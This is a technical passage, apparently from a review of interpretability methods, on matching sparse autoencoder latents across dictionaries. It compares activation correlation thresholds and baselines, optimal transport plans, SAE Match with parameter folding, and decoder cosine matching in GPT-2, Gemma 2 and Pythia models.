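However, the experimenter was judging descriptions, which are often wrong. One latent at layer 0 responds to the words "pad" and "pads", but GPT-3.5 described it as about padding or cushioning. Its partner at layer 1 has a description about objects with flat surfaces. Their correlation is 0.99, so they are almost certainly counterparts, yet someone reading only the descriptions would probably reject them. Such mistakes push the threshold up. Vague descriptions can push it down. For example, two latents with a Jaccard similarity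 of only 0.49 both have descriptions about seriousness and urgency.

A binary search is also sensitive to individual mistakes, because one early wrong answer sends it into the wrong half of the range. The value 0.95 is best understood as a cautious working value for these GPT-2 dictionaries, with no particular reason to expect it to suit another model or similarity measure.

Stecher and colleagues pair latents by Hungarian assignment, then accept pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. They follow latents across training checkpoints, so the model changes between dictionaries, and a threshold of 0.95 could end a lineage whenever training refined a feature. The lower threshold allows for gradual change but also accepts much weaker matches. At a correlation of 0.5, a linear prediction from one latent's activations explains only a quarter of the variance in the other's.

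*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* uses the middle value, 0.7, to compare dictionaries trained on different collections of text for two text-embedding models, Gemini and Nemotron. Depending on the collections compared, between 22.0% and 48.9% of the latents had a match in the Gemini dictionaries. For Nemotron, the range was 29.3% to 60.7%. A stricter threshold would lower all of these figures even if the dictionaries stayed the same, so a share of matched latents means little without the threshold used.

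### What a random baseline adds

A baseline shows which scores the same procedure would produce if no latents truly corresponded. It has to repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of the best partner, because the best of many chance scores can be high. Suppose a latent fires on 4 of 10,000 tokens and is compared with 24,576 unrelated latents that each fire on 4 random tokens. About 39 of them will share one token with it by chance, and each of these pairs has a Pearson correlation of 0.25. The nearest neighbour therefore scores 0.25 or more, even though the average chance score is close to zero.

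Shuffling is the simplest way to build a baseline. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* shuffles the token positions for one of two models and repeats the matching. Each neuron keeps the same activation values, but they no longer line up with the other model's. The number of mutual nearest neighbours falls to roughly 20 to 100. It can't fall to zero, because the highest score in any table of similarity scores is always a mutual match.

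Full shuffling can underestimate chance agreement when activations come in runs, as they do for a latent that tracks the topic of a passage. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) compares multimodal models over 13,383 short segments of the television series *Friends*. To preserve the runs, it shifts one model's whole record by the same number of segments, and it solves the Hungarian assignment again at every shift. The p-value is roughly the share of shifts whose average correlation is at least as high as the unshifted one.

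Other baselines address different doubts. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) includes a comparison with autoencoders trained on a randomised copy of Pythia-70m, which shows how much similarity arises without anything the model learned. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) compares each neuron's best correlation with real neurons in other models to its best correlation with random mixtures of those neurons. The difference is the "excess correlation":

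$$\varrho_i = \text{mean over models of}\left(\max_j \rho_{ij} - \max_j \bar\rho_{ij}\right),$$

where $\bar\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation with the $j$th random mixture. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one GPT-2 medium model exceeded 0.5. The paper concedes that there is no principled threshold, and *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) kept the value of 0.5 when it followed such neurons across checkpoints. An excess of 0.5 is a stricter requirement than the plain correlation of 0.5 that Stecher and colleagues use, because it comes on top of the baseline.

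Some studies set their thresholds without a chance baseline. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* reports that Mamba latents' best Jaccard scores with Pythia latents ranged from 0.234 to 0.411. It bases its alignment threshold of 0.35 on that range, and says random pairs are needed to measure what scores chance would produce. Stecher and colleagues shuffle activations 1,000 times for each pair of checkpoints, but they use the result to classify how matched latents change, not to set their threshold of 0.5.

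Two latents can correlate above chance without being the same latent. A latent for "evidence" and a latent for evidence in court would easily beat any shuffled baseline, because they do fire together. A baseline therefore sets only a minimum for the threshold, and deciding whether two latents are equivalent takes more than correlation. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) suggests also reporting how many matched pairs pass a test of their effect on the model's output.

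### What splitting does to a score

A short calculation shows where the square root in the score for a clean split comes from. Let the broad latent, or parent, have activation $z$ on each token. A narrower latent, or child, has the same activation $z$ on some of those tokens and 0 on all others. Call the average squared activation of a latent its energy, and write $m$ for the parent's energy and $m_1$ for the child's. The product of the two activations is $z^2$ wherever the child fires and 0 elsewhere, so its average is also $m_1$. The uncentred correlation is then

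$$c = \frac{m_1}{\sqrt{m \, m_1}} = \sqrt{\frac{m_1}{m}} = \sqrt{s},$$

where $s$ is the child's share of the parent's energy. To reach 0.95, a child needs a share of $0.95^2$, or about 90%.

The children's shares add up to 100%, so the threshold also limits how many of them can pass:

| Threshold | Energy share a child needs | Most children that can pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25% | 4 |
| 0.70 | 49% | 2 |
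| 0.95 | about 90% | 1 |

Pearson correlation is slightly stricter. If all activations are 0 or 1 and the parent fires on a fraction $p$ of tokens, the score is $\sqrt{s(1-p)/(1-sp)}$, which is always below $\sqrt{s}$. The gap is negligible for rare latents, but if the parent fires on a fifth of all tokens, the child must fire on about 92% of those tokens to reach 0.95.

Energy depends on the square of the activation, so a share of energy can differ greatly from a share of tokens. In the earlier example, $u$ fires at 6 on the 40 tokens it shares with $v$ and at 1 on the other 60, so the 40 shared tokens hold 96% of $u$'s energy. Latent $v$ would pass a threshold of 0.95 even though it does not fire on 60 of the 100 tokens where $u$ fires.

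A high threshold and a one-to-one assignment can both miss a split. Suppose a parent latent splits cleanly into two children with 60% and 40% of its energy, whose similarity scores with the parent are 0.77 and 0.63. With a threshold of 0.95, a researcher would record one disappearing latent and two appearing ones, even though the children together reproduce the parent's activations exactly. With a one-to-one assignment and a threshold of 0.5, the researcher could instead record one persisting latent and one new one.

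Lowering the threshold is also risky when matches form a chain. Two children that each hold a different third of a parent's energy both score 0.58 with the parent. At a threshold of 0.5, a chain could lead from one child at the first checkpoint to the parent at the second and the other child at the third, even though the two children would never fire on the same token.

One way to detect a split is to predict one latent from several latents together. Li and colleagues predicted each unit of one image network from a few units of another using LASSO, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero. In the 60/40 split, the sum of the two children has a correlation of exactly 1 with the parent. Necessity also helps detect the split, since it is 1 for both children.

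### Matching as transport

Optimal transport, the mathematics of moving material at the lowest total cost, allows partial links. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) explains it with warehouses. Every unit in the first network is a warehouse that must ship out its stock, and every unit in the second is a warehouse that receives deliveries. Shipping costs more between units that respond differently. All senders ship equal amounts, and all receivers take equal amounts. If the networks are the same size, the cheapest plan normally sends each warehouse's entire stock to a single receiver, which is a one-to-one matching. If the sizes differ, some warehouses have to divide their stock.

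Transport removes a bias towards wide dictionaries. Khosla and Williams consider two networks, X and Y, with three units each and nothing in common, and a third network, Z, made up of copies of all six units. Nearest-neighbour matching gives both X and Y a perfect similarity score with Z. Transport gives each a score of 0.5, because half of each network's weight has to go to units in Z that have no counterpart in that network.

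Suvorikova and colleagues adapted the idea to sparse autoencoders in November 2026. Their main change is to the amounts. A latent that contributes a great deal to the reconstruction should count for more than one that rarely fires, so each latent's weight is its share of its dictionary's total energy:

$$a_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}[h_j^2]}{\sum_\ell \mathbb{E}[h_\ell^2]},$$

where $h_j$ is the activation of latent $j$, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the text, and all decoder directions have length one. The weights $b_k$ of the second dictionary follow the same formula.

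The next step sets a cost for every pair of latents. With activation similarity, the cost is

$$c_{jk} = 2(1 - \rho_{jk}),$$

where $\rho_{jk}$ is the uncentred correlation. The cost is 0 for latents that always fire in proportion and 2 for latents that never fire together. The same framework can use decoder directions or effects on the model's output instead.

A transport plan is a table $P$ in which $P_{jk}$ is the amount of weight that latent $j$ sends to latent $k$. Row $j$ must add up to $a_j$ and column $k$ to $b_k$. Among all such tables, the method selects the one that minimises

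$$\sum_{j,k} c_{jk} P_{jk} + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, a \otimes b).$$

The first term is the shipping cost. The second, weighted by $\varepsilon$, measures how far the plan is from $a_j b_k$, the plan that ignores similarity. A larger $\varepsilon$ spreads each latent over more partners. The standard way to find the plan is Sinkhorn iteration, which starts from the table $a_j b_k e^{-c_{jk}/\varepsilon}$ and alternately rescales its rows and columns until each row $j$ sums to $a_j$ and each column $k$ sums to $b_k$.

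Finally, dividing each entry of the plan by the latent's weight gives the fraction of that weight assigned to each counterpart, $T_{jk} = P_{jk}/a_j$. These fractions sum to 1 for every latent. Multiplying each entry of the plan by its cost and summing the results gives a single measure of how much the two dictionaries differ, which researchers can break down by latent.

The table from the beginning of this section shows how the result differs from a one-to-one assignment. Suppose A1 and A2 hold 70% and 30% of the energy in their dictionary, and B1 and B2 hold 60% and 40% in theirs. With $\varepsilon = 0$, the cheapest plan is

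| | B1 | B2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| A2 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

A1 sends 43% of its weight to B1 and 57% to B2, so the pair with the highest score keeps a partial link. All of A2's weight goes to B1 but makes up only half of B1's weight, so the fractions depend on the direction.

### Splitting and absorption in the transport plan

For a clean split, the fractions equal the energy shares. If a parent's two children hold 60% and 40% of its energy, 60% of its weight goes to the first and 40% to the second. A strict threshold would have recorded the parent as having disappeared. The cost is still nonzero, at $0.6 \times 0.45 + 0.4 \times 0.74$, or about 0.56, on a scale where 2 means no relation.

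This calculation includes only the parent and its children, so the row and column totals allow only one plan, whatever the costs are. The result shows how to interpret the fractions when the right latents have already been grouped, but not that the method would find the children among thousands of other latents.

The absorption result tests the costs a little more. Take the latents for "starts with S" and "short" again, both firing at 1, and suppose that 10 of the 100 tokens on which "starts with S" fires are the word "short". In a second dictionary, an absorbing latent has taken over those 10 tokens and fires there at $\sqrt{2}$. The similarities are

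| | Remaining general latent | Absorbing latent |
|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" | 0.949 | 0.316 |
| "Short" | 0 | 1 |

With a threshold of 0.95, a researcher would conclude that "starts with S" had disappeared. The best transport plan sends 90% of the weight of "starts with S" to the remaining general latent and 10% to the absorbing latent, and sends all the weight of "short" to the absorbing latent. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that, in this model, the fraction sent to the absorbing latent converges to the absorbed share of the general latent's energy as $\varepsilon$ approaches 0.

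The proof assumes that the general and specific activations are proportional wherever both features occur, and again leaves out all other latents. It also depends on the choice of cost. Suvorikova and colleagues construct a case in which costs based on the model's output favour the opposite plan, which moves as much of the specific latent's weight as possible to the remaining general latent.

In a full dictionary, matches draw on the same limited weight. Suppose a latent has 5% of the energy in one dictionary and its only true counterpart has 4% in the other. The plan can assign at most 80% of the first latent's weight to its counterpart and must assign the remaining 20% to other latents. It must also assign all the weight of a latent that has no counterpart, so the plan alone cannot show that a latent has disappeared.

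To identify such latents, Suvorikova and colleagues count only the fraction that goes to partners below a chosen cost, so the method again needs a threshold. A similarity of 0.95 corresponds to a cost of 0.10, but the smaller child in the 60/40 split has a cost of 0.74. A limit strict enough to guarantee near-identical partners would again miss the split. They also analyse a version that can leave some weight undelivered for a penalty, but the size of the penalty must also be chosen.

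The value of $\varepsilon$ matters as well. If a dictionary has $M$ equally weighted latents that never fire together, comparing it with itself should send every latent entirely to its own copy. The actual fraction is

$$\frac{1}{1 + (M-1)e^{-2/\varepsilon}}.$$

When a dictionary is compared with itself at $\varepsilon = 0.30$, 93% of the weight stays with the same latent for 64 latents but only 20% for 3,072, so the same setting spreads the weight far more in a wide dictionary than in a narrow one. The problem also appears in real dictionaries. When Suvorikova and colleagues compared Pythia-160M dictionaries with themselves at $\varepsilon = 0.10$, only 28% to 29% of the weight stayed with the same latent. A smaller $\varepsilon$ spreads the weight less but makes the plan more sensitive to errors in the costs. If each cost is off by at most $\delta$, the entries of the plan can change by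 up to $2\delta/\varepsilon$ in total. A self-comparison is therefore a useful check before interpreting any fraction computed between two dictionaries.

Suvorikova and colleagues designed the framework for two dictionaries that are trained at the same location in a model and reconstruct the same activation vectors. Activation costs require only shared tokens, so the calculation would also run for dictionaries at different layers, but the energy shares would then describe different vectors. If a layer adds something large to the residual stream, the energy share of every latent that doesn't represent the addition can fall. The plan may then have to assign part of a latent's weight to unrelated latents, even if an exact counterpart exists in the next layer.

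## Matching by decoder weights

Decoder matching links latents whose decoder directions are similar. It needs no text, because the directions are part of the trained weights. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which equals their inner product, $d_j \cdot d_k$, when both have length one. Identical directions score 1, directions at right angles score 0 and opposite directions score −1.

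### Why directions carry over from layer to layer

Matching decoder weights across layers assumes that the residual stream keeps roughly the same coordinates. This is plausible because each layer adds to the stream without overwriting it, so a vector that marks text as French normally stays in the sum. If the next layer strengthens the signal, the vector gets longer but still points the same way.

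The direction that represents French text changes if a layer adds something new whenever the text is French. Suppose the original vector has length 1, and each of the next five layers adds a vector of length 0.5 at right angles to all the earlier ones. The cosine between neighbouring layers stays between 0.89 and 0.94, but the cosine between the first direction and the last is 0.67. Latents that track this signal at different layers could still fire on exactly the same tokens, so their activation correlation could stay at 1.

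Balcells and colleagues considered decoder cosine for GPT-2 small and listed two weaknesses, this kind of drift and the fact that the comparison ignores the data passing through the model. Suvorikova and colleagues prove with a constructed example that two latents can share a decoder direction and never fire on the same token. Balcells and colleagues did not pursue decoder cosine because early results were unpromising.

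### SAE Match

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, developed decoder comparison into a one-to-one matching method called SAE Match. Given dictionaries $A$ and $B$ with $M$ latents each, the method finds the permutation $\pi$ with the smallest total squared error between matched decoder columns:

$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \big\| d^A_j - d^B_{\pi(j)} \big\|^2.$$

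Expanding the error for one pair shows how to solve this:

$$\| d^A_j - d^B_k \|^2 = \| d^A_j \|^2 + \| d^B_k \|^2 - 2\, d^A_j \cdot d^B_k.$$

Every permutation uses every column exactly once, so the sum of the squared lengths is always the same. Minimising the error is therefore the same as maximising the sum of the inner products, an assignment problem that the Hungarian algorithm can solve. If all columns have length one, the solution is the one-to-one matching with the highest total cosine similarity.

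Columns of length one carry no information about how strongly a latent fires. In Gemma 2, the vectors in the residual stream get longer from layer to layer, and Balagansky and colleagues observed that the JumpReLU thresholds of the *Gemma Scope* dictionaries rise with them. They use the thresholds as a measure of scale, through a step called parameter folding. Let $e_j$ be the encoder weights of latent $j$, $b_j$ its encoder bias and $\theta_j$ its threshold. Folding replaces them with

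$$d_j' = \theta_j d_j, \qquad e_j' = \frac{e_j}{\theta_j}, \qquad b_j' = \frac{b_j}{\theta_j}, \qquad \theta_j' = 1.$$

The activation shrinks by a factor of $\theta_j$ and the decoder column grows by the same factor, so the autoencoder's output does not change.

A small example with two latents in each dictionary shows how folding can change the matches:

| Latent | Threshold | Decoder direction | Folded column |
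|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| A2 | 4 | (0.6, 0.8) | (2.4, 3.2) |
| B1 | 4 | (0.8, 0.6) | (3.2, 2.4) |
| B2 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

If the encoder gives A2 a value of 10, which is above its threshold of 4, A2 adds $10 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8)$ to the reconstruction. After folding, the value is 2.5, which is above the new threshold of 1, and A2 still adds $2.5 \times (2.4, 3.2) = (6, 8)$. An original value of 3 becomes 0.75 after folding. Both values are below their thresholds, so A2 adds nothing in either case.

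Without folding, the best assignment is A1–B1 and A2–B2. Each pair has a cosine of 0.8, and the total squared error is 0.8. The alternative, A1–B2 and A2–B1, has a total squared error of 2.08 because A1 and B2 are orthogonal. With folding, the first assignment has an error of 21.2 and the second 3.28, so the method chooses the second. This pairs the two latents with high thresholds, A2 and B1, whose cosine is 0.96, but it also pairs the orthogonal A1 and B2.

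The inner product of two folded columns is $\theta^A_j \theta^B_k$ times their cosine, so pairs of latents with high thresholds count for more in the total. Doubling every threshold in dictionary $B$ would double the total for every assignment and leave the best assignment unchanged. Uniform growth of the residual stream from one layer to the next therefore can't affect a matching based on decoder columns alone. Folding can affect the matching only if thresholds differ within a dictionary.

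Balagansky and colleagues, however, add the squared errors of the encoder and decoder weights in their main experiments. Folding divides the encoder weights by the thresholds, so higher thresholds reduce the encoder's influence on the matching and increase the decoder's. Part of any benefit from folding may come from this shift, because encoder weights are much worse for matching than decoder weights.

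### Tests on Gemma 2 2B

Balagansky and colleagues tested SAE Match on *Gemma Scope* dictionaries, using one dictionary per layer of Gemma 2 2B, each with about 16,000 latents. For most layers, they chose dictionaries with around 70 latents active on an average token. Without reordering, the error between neighbouring dictionaries was high, so latents with the same number were not generally counterparts. Folded matching had a lower error than unfolded matching when they measured both with folded weights. This is weak evidence for folding, because folded matching minimises exactly this error.

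Comparing the descriptions of matched latents provides a more independent test. The website Neuronpedia catalogues latents and has a description of each one written by the language model GPT-4o. Balagansky and colleagues gave pairs of these descriptions to a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, and asked whether they meant the same thing, might mean the same thing or were different. Each experiment used about 1,600 judgements, from 100 chains of matched latents across 16 layers. Matching with folding produced more favourable judgements than matching without it. Pairs with a low weight error tended to have similar descriptions, while a high error usually meant that no similar latent was available.

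The SAE Match paper also computes a matching score, the probability that paired latents fire together, using 100 samples each from OpenWebText, WikiText and a collection of code, with each sample cut to 1,024 tokens. The score is useful because SAE Match uses no text to pair latents, so the matches cannot have been fitted to these samples.

Before about layer 10, almost no pairs received the label "same". The matching score was also lower in these layers but did not fall to zero, so many of the matches there may be better than their descriptions indicate. Balagansky and colleagues suggest that early latents respond to several unrelated things. A short description covers only one of them, so the descriptions of two equivalent latents could cover different ones.

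Uneven sparsity is another likely cause. The dictionaries for layers 0 to 4 average 46, 40, 141, 59 and 125 active latents per token. Layer 1 has about 40 active latents and layer 2 has 141, so a one-to-one matching can give at most 28% of the active latents at layer 2 an active partner. This explanation works less well for layers 5 to 9, where the averages are all between 68 and 73 but the "same" label is still rare.

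Between layers 19 and 20, matching by decoder weights alone scored about as well as matching by both sets of weights, while matching by encoder weights alone scored far lower. Unlike decoder weights, encoder weights have to detect when a latent should fire, without responding to other latents that point in similar directions. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) measured the cosine between each latent's encoder and decoder vectors in the dictionaries for the larger Gemma 2 9B. The cosine averaged about 0.8 in a typical layer but only about 0.55 in early layers.

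Balagansky and colleagues also used the matches to skip a layer of the model. They encoded the residual stream at one layer, moved each activation to the matched latent in the next layer's dictionary, and decoded the result with that dictionary. From layer 10 onwards, this did little damage to the model's predictions. But at layers 20 and 21, carrying the earlier layer's reconstruction forward without matching increased the prediction loss less than using the matches did. The damage may therefore be small mostly because a single layer changes the residual stream so little.

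The same comparison used five dictionaries of different sparsity at each layer. The matched reconstruction explained the most variance when about 70 latents were active. With fewer active latents, the dictionaries probably lost too much of the original vector, and with more than 100 there were more chances to activate a wrongly matched latent.

All of these results come from *Gemma Scope* autoencoders. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gemma Scope used the same random seed for every autoencoder. Dictionaries of the same shape therefore start training from the same weights, which could lead latents at neighbouring layers towards the same directions. The paper concludes that the positive results of SAE Match probably depend on the shared seed. Testing this would require training new dictionaries for Gemma 2 with a different seed at each layer.

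### Composing permutations

A permutation from layer 10 to layer 11 and another from layer 11 to layer 12 together give a permutation from layer 10 to layer 12. In matrix form,

$$P^{(10 \to 12)} \approx P^{(11 \to 12)} P^{(10 \to 11)}.$$

The alternative is to match layers 10 and 12 directly. Balagansky and colleagues compared direct matching with composition from layers 10, 12 and 20 to every later layer, again using GPT-4o mini's judgements of the descriptions. Composition worked adequately over short distances, especially late in the model, but became worse than direct matching as the distance grew. Similarity in meaning declined gradually and remained substantial for about five layers.

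Errors accumulate in a composed permutation because each step starts from the previous step's match. If each step were correct for 90% of latents and errors were never corrected, only 59% of latents would still be matched correctly after five steps. Direct matching takes only one step, but the directions it compares may have drifted further apart.

A composed path also continues through every layer, because a permutation gives every latent a partner. In the folding example, the folded matching pairs A1 with the unrelated B2, so a path starting at A1 would continue through B2 to B2's match in the next layer. The path would look complete even though its later latents were unrelated to A1. Recording the score of each match and cutting the path where the score is low prevents this.

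### The cosine rule

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, dropped the one-to-one requirement. They match a latent with direction $d$ to the latent in the other dictionary with the highest cosine:

$$j = \arg\max_k \; d \cdot d^B_k.$$

This method matches each latent to the one with the nearest decoder direction, so several latents can share a partner. Laptev and colleagues mostly apply it backwards, starting from a latent in the residual stream after a layer and looking for its closest match before the layer. They also search the layer's attention and MLP outputs to find out where the latent came from, and use the links to build graphs through the model.

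If a "math" latent splits into "algebra" and "geometry" at the next layer, the backward cosine rule can find both links, because both narrow latents can choose "math". SAE Match and the forward rule can find only one, because they allow "math" only one partner. When two latents merge into one, the forward rule can find both links, but the backward rule finds only one.

Splitting also affects decoder scores differently from activation scores. Suppose each narrow latent's direction is an equal mix of the "math" direction and a component of its own at right angles to it. Each then has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.71, with "math", however many narrow latents there are. If ten narrow latents divided the activity of "math" equally, each would have an uncentred activation correlation of only 0.32 with it. A cosine threshold of 0.7 would therefore keep all ten links, while an activation threshold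 of 0.5 would keep none. The cosines would be lower if the narrow latents' directions differed more from that of "math".

A looser version of the rule keeps the $k$ closest partners, so it can record a split and a merger at once. Either version still needs a threshold above the similarity expected by chance. If decoder directions were random in 768 dimensions, the closest of 24,576 would have an expected cosine of only about 0.15. Real decoder directions are not spread evenly, so unrelated latents can score higher. However, *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (Droste, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) reports that a threshold as strict as 0.7 would miss most of the strong causal links it identified in Pythia-160M.

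Laptev and colleagues compared the cosine rule with SAE Match on layers 14 and 15 of Gemma 2 2B. They used each set of matches to carry activations from one dictionary to the other, then measured how much of the variance in the later layer's vectors the result explained. The cosine rule explained the most. This is partly expected because the rule matches each latent to its closest partner, whereas a one-to-one assignment sometimes has to use a more distant one.

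In the comparison, folding also helped to put the activations on the right scale for the next layer, but it hardly affected which permutation the algorithm found, except in a variant that also used the encoder biases. The earlier study, which reported better results with folding, measured the quality of descriptions instead. The later result covers only one pair of layers, but it agrees with the algebra above, in which uniform growth cannot change a decoder-only matching.

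### What each method costs

Decoder matching needs no data, whereas Balcells and colleagues used 10 million tokens to match GPT-2 small's dictionaries by activation. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) uses decoder cosine similarity to compare dictionaries of different widths, both because it takes less computation and because a latent's decoder direction captures its effect on the reconstruction.

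Comparing the decoder weights of two dictionaries, each with 24,576 directions of 768 entries, takes $24{,}576^2 \times 768$ multiplications, or about 460 billion. Activation matching compares lists with one entry per token, so 10 million tokens require $24{,}576^2 \times 10^7$ multiplications, or about 6 quadrillion. That is 13,000 times as many, not counting the computation needed to run the model and its autoencoders on the text. Software that skips zero activations can avoid many of these multiplications, but decoder matching still takes far less computation.

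A full table of scores for two neighbouring layers takes up 2.4 gigabytes at four bytes per score. Decoder matching with the cosine rule doesn't need the full table, because a program can compute the scores for a few hundred latents at a time, record their best partners and discard the other scores. It therefore uses little more memory than the two decoders take up, which is about 75 megabytes each. Activation matching usually keeps the whole table in memory, because every new batch of text updates every entry.

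A one-to-one assignment adds the same amount of computation to either method, and doubling the dictionary width makes the Hungarian algorithm about eight times slower. *Motion-Compensated Weight Compression* (2026) addresses the same problem in aligning blocks of model weights. It describes an approximation that takes less compute, keeping only a few promising candidates for each block and then pairing them greedily. The cosine rule needs no assignment step.

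### Where decoder matching cannot be applied

Two directions must have the same number of entries to have an inner product, which rules out some comparisons even within one model. *Gemma Scope* has autoencoders for the residual stream and MLP outputs of Gemma 2 2B, where vectors have 2,304 entries, but it trains its attention autoencoders on an intermediate vector with 2,048. Laptev and colleagues therefore could not compare the attention dictionaries with the others, and trained new ones on the attention output just before it joins the residual stream, which also has 2,304 entries.

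Decoder directions from separately trained language models can't be compared directly, even when the models' activation spaces have the same dimension, because their axes are unrelated. A cosine can still be computed for every pair of latents, but it is meaningless. Comparing the models by decoder direction first requires a map from one space to the other, and fitting that map normally takes activations from both models on the same text.

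SAE Match also requires both dictionaries to have the same width, because a permutation pairs every latent in one with exactly one latent in the other. The cosine rule works for any two widths, provided the directions belong to the same space.

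## Where activation matching and decoder matching disagree

Activation correlation depends on when latents fire, while decoder cosine depends on what they add to the reconstruction. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that neither score constrains the other, even for two latents at the same point in a model. Their proof uses two small constructions in which the latents reconstruct the activation vector exactly.

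### Two extreme cases

Two latents can have the same decoder direction and never fire together. In one construction, the activation vector always lies along a single direction, with varying strength $z$. One latent fires when $z$ is at most 2, and the other when $z$ is above 2. When active, each takes the value $z$ and adds the same direction, so the cosine between their decoder directions is 1 and their activation similarity is 0. If the direction stood for negative sentiment, one latent would fire on mildly critical reviews and the other on furious ones.

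An ordinary encoder could not produce exactly this pair, because the activation of a ReLU or JumpReLU latent can't rise with $z$ along a single line and then drop back to zero, as the "mild" latent's would have to. But real activation vectors have many other components, which an encoder can use to split one direction among several latents. Suppose a dictionary has one latent for French in recipes and another for French in contracts, and both add the vector that marks text as French. Their decoder vectors have a cosine of 1, but the latents never fire on the same token. Narrow latents that result from a split can have this relationship.

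Conversely, two latents can have identical activations but different decoder directions. This happens when the activation vector is $z(g_1 + g_2)$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are orthogonal, and one latent has decoder direction $g_1$, the other has $g_2$, and both activate with value $z$. Their activation similarity is 1 and their decoder cosine similarity is 0. For example, a model might use one direction to mark text inside brackets and another to mark that a closing bracket is due. Latents for these two directions would fire on the same tokens but add different vectors.

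Training tends to remove such a pair from a single dictionary, because one latent pointing halfway between the two directions could replace both, with an activation of $\sqrt{2}\,z$ instead of a total of $2z$. The pattern arises more easily across layers, because a model can cancel an early vector and write a new one on the same tokens.

In each construction, one method produces ties that the other can break. If two dictionaries both contain the two French latents, all the cosines between those latents' decoder directions are 1, and only activation matching can pair the recipe latent in one dictionary with the recipe latent in the other. With the bracket latents, all the activation similarities are 1, and only decoder matching can distinguish the correct pairs.

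The constructions show that disagreement is possible, but not how often it occurs. Suvorikova and colleagues also trained five dictionaries of 64 latents, from different seeds, on one layer of TinyStories-1M, a tiny language model trained on children's stories. Only about 1% of latents had a nearest neighbour with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7, compared with 29% to 31% for activation similarity, depending on the topic of the text.

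Under one-to-one matching, the average score was 0.57 for uncentred activation similarity, 0.48 for Pearson correlation and 0.41 for decoder cosine. Part of the gap between uncentred similarity and decoder cosine comes from how often the latents fire. With 16 of 64 latents active on every token, two unrelated latents can have an uncentred similarity of up to about 0.25 by chance.

### How both scores enter into causal similarity

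Suvorikova and colleagues connect the two scores through a third, which measures whether two latents affect the model's output in similar ways. Let $F$ be the function that turns the activation vector $a$ into an output, such as the scores for the next token. Removing latent $j$'s contribution changes the output by

$$e_j = F(a - h_j d_j) - F(a),$$

where $h_j$ is the latent's activation and $d_j$ its decoder direction. The causal similarity of two latents is the uncentred correlation between these changes:

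$$s_{jk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[e_j \cdot e_k]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|e_j\|^2 \; \mathbb{E}\|e_k\|^2}}.$$

If the contribution is small, the change is approximately $-h_j J d_j$. Here $J$ is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the response of each output to a small change in each entry of $a$. If $J$ is the same for every input, it comes out of the average, and the numerator becomes $\mathbb{E}[h_j h_k]\,(Jd_j \cdot Jd_k)$. Dividing by the sizes of the two effects leaves a product:

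$$s_{jk} = \rho_{jk} \times \cos(Jd_j,\, Jd_k),$$

where $\rho_{jk}$ is the uncentred activation similarity. For example, an activation similarity of 0.8 and a transformed cosine of 0.5 give a causal similarity of 0.4.

Causal similarity can't exceed activation similarity, because a cosine never exceeds 1. Two latents that rarely fire together therefore can't score highly, even if their directions agree closely. The two French latents score 0, even though each has the same kind of effect when it fires.

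Decoder cosine gives no comparable limit, because how similar two latents' effects are depends on the angle between their directions after $J$ is applied. Two directions can be orthogonal and have identical effects, or be nearly parallel and have opposite effects. As an example of the second case, suppose $u$ and $v$ are orthogonal unit vectors and two latents have decoder directions $u + 0.1v$ and $u - 0.1v$. The cosine between these directions is 0.98, but if the output responds only to $v$, the latents push it in opposite directions.

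The factorisation makes the strong assumption that $J$ is the same for every token. The layers above a given point in a transformer are nonlinear, so $J$ varies between tokens. A similar upper bound still holds if activation similarity gives more weight to tokens where the output is sensitive to the two latents. The first-order approximation can also fail when a latent's contribution is large. For example, suppose $F(z) = z + Kz^3$ and removing a contribution of size 1 moves $z$ from 0 to $-1$. The slope at $z = 0$ is 1 for any $K$, so the first-order estimate of the change in $F$ is $-1$, but the true change is $-1-K$.

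Both latents must also be at the same location so that they share one Jacobian. For different layers, the same algebra would give $\cos(J_1d_j, J_2d_k)$, where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the Jacobians for the two layers. The plain decoder cosine is a good guide to this quantity only if the layers in between barely change the directions and the output's response to them.

### GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B

Two studies of real dictionaries reached different conclusions about decoder cosine. Balcells and colleagues dropped it after early results on GPT-2 small, without publishing any figures. They describe it as less useful on its own and suggest that combining it with a statistical measure might work better. Their paper also contains limited evidence in its favour, though only for related latents within a layer, not for counterparts in neighbouring layers. They grouped latents by co-firing, without using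 decoder directions, and same-layer latents in the groups they illustrate had cosines of at least 0.75.

Laptev and colleagues conclude from tests on Gemma 2 2B that decoder cosine is a good proxy for activation correlation. They took 250 samples from each of four collections (general web text, children's stories, mathematics and Python code) and chose five random tokens per sample. For every active latent in the residual stream after a layer, they found the latent with the closest direction in each of three places: the residual stream before the layer, the MLP output and the attention output. They recorded which of the three matches were active on the same token. There are eight possible combinations, including "From nowhere", in which none of the three was active.

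If cosine indicates co-firing, then groups where the MLP match is active, for example, should have a higher cosine with that match. Laptev and colleagues compared each pair of groups with a Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in the other. They repeated the tests for every layer and collection and counted how many gave a p-value below 0.001.

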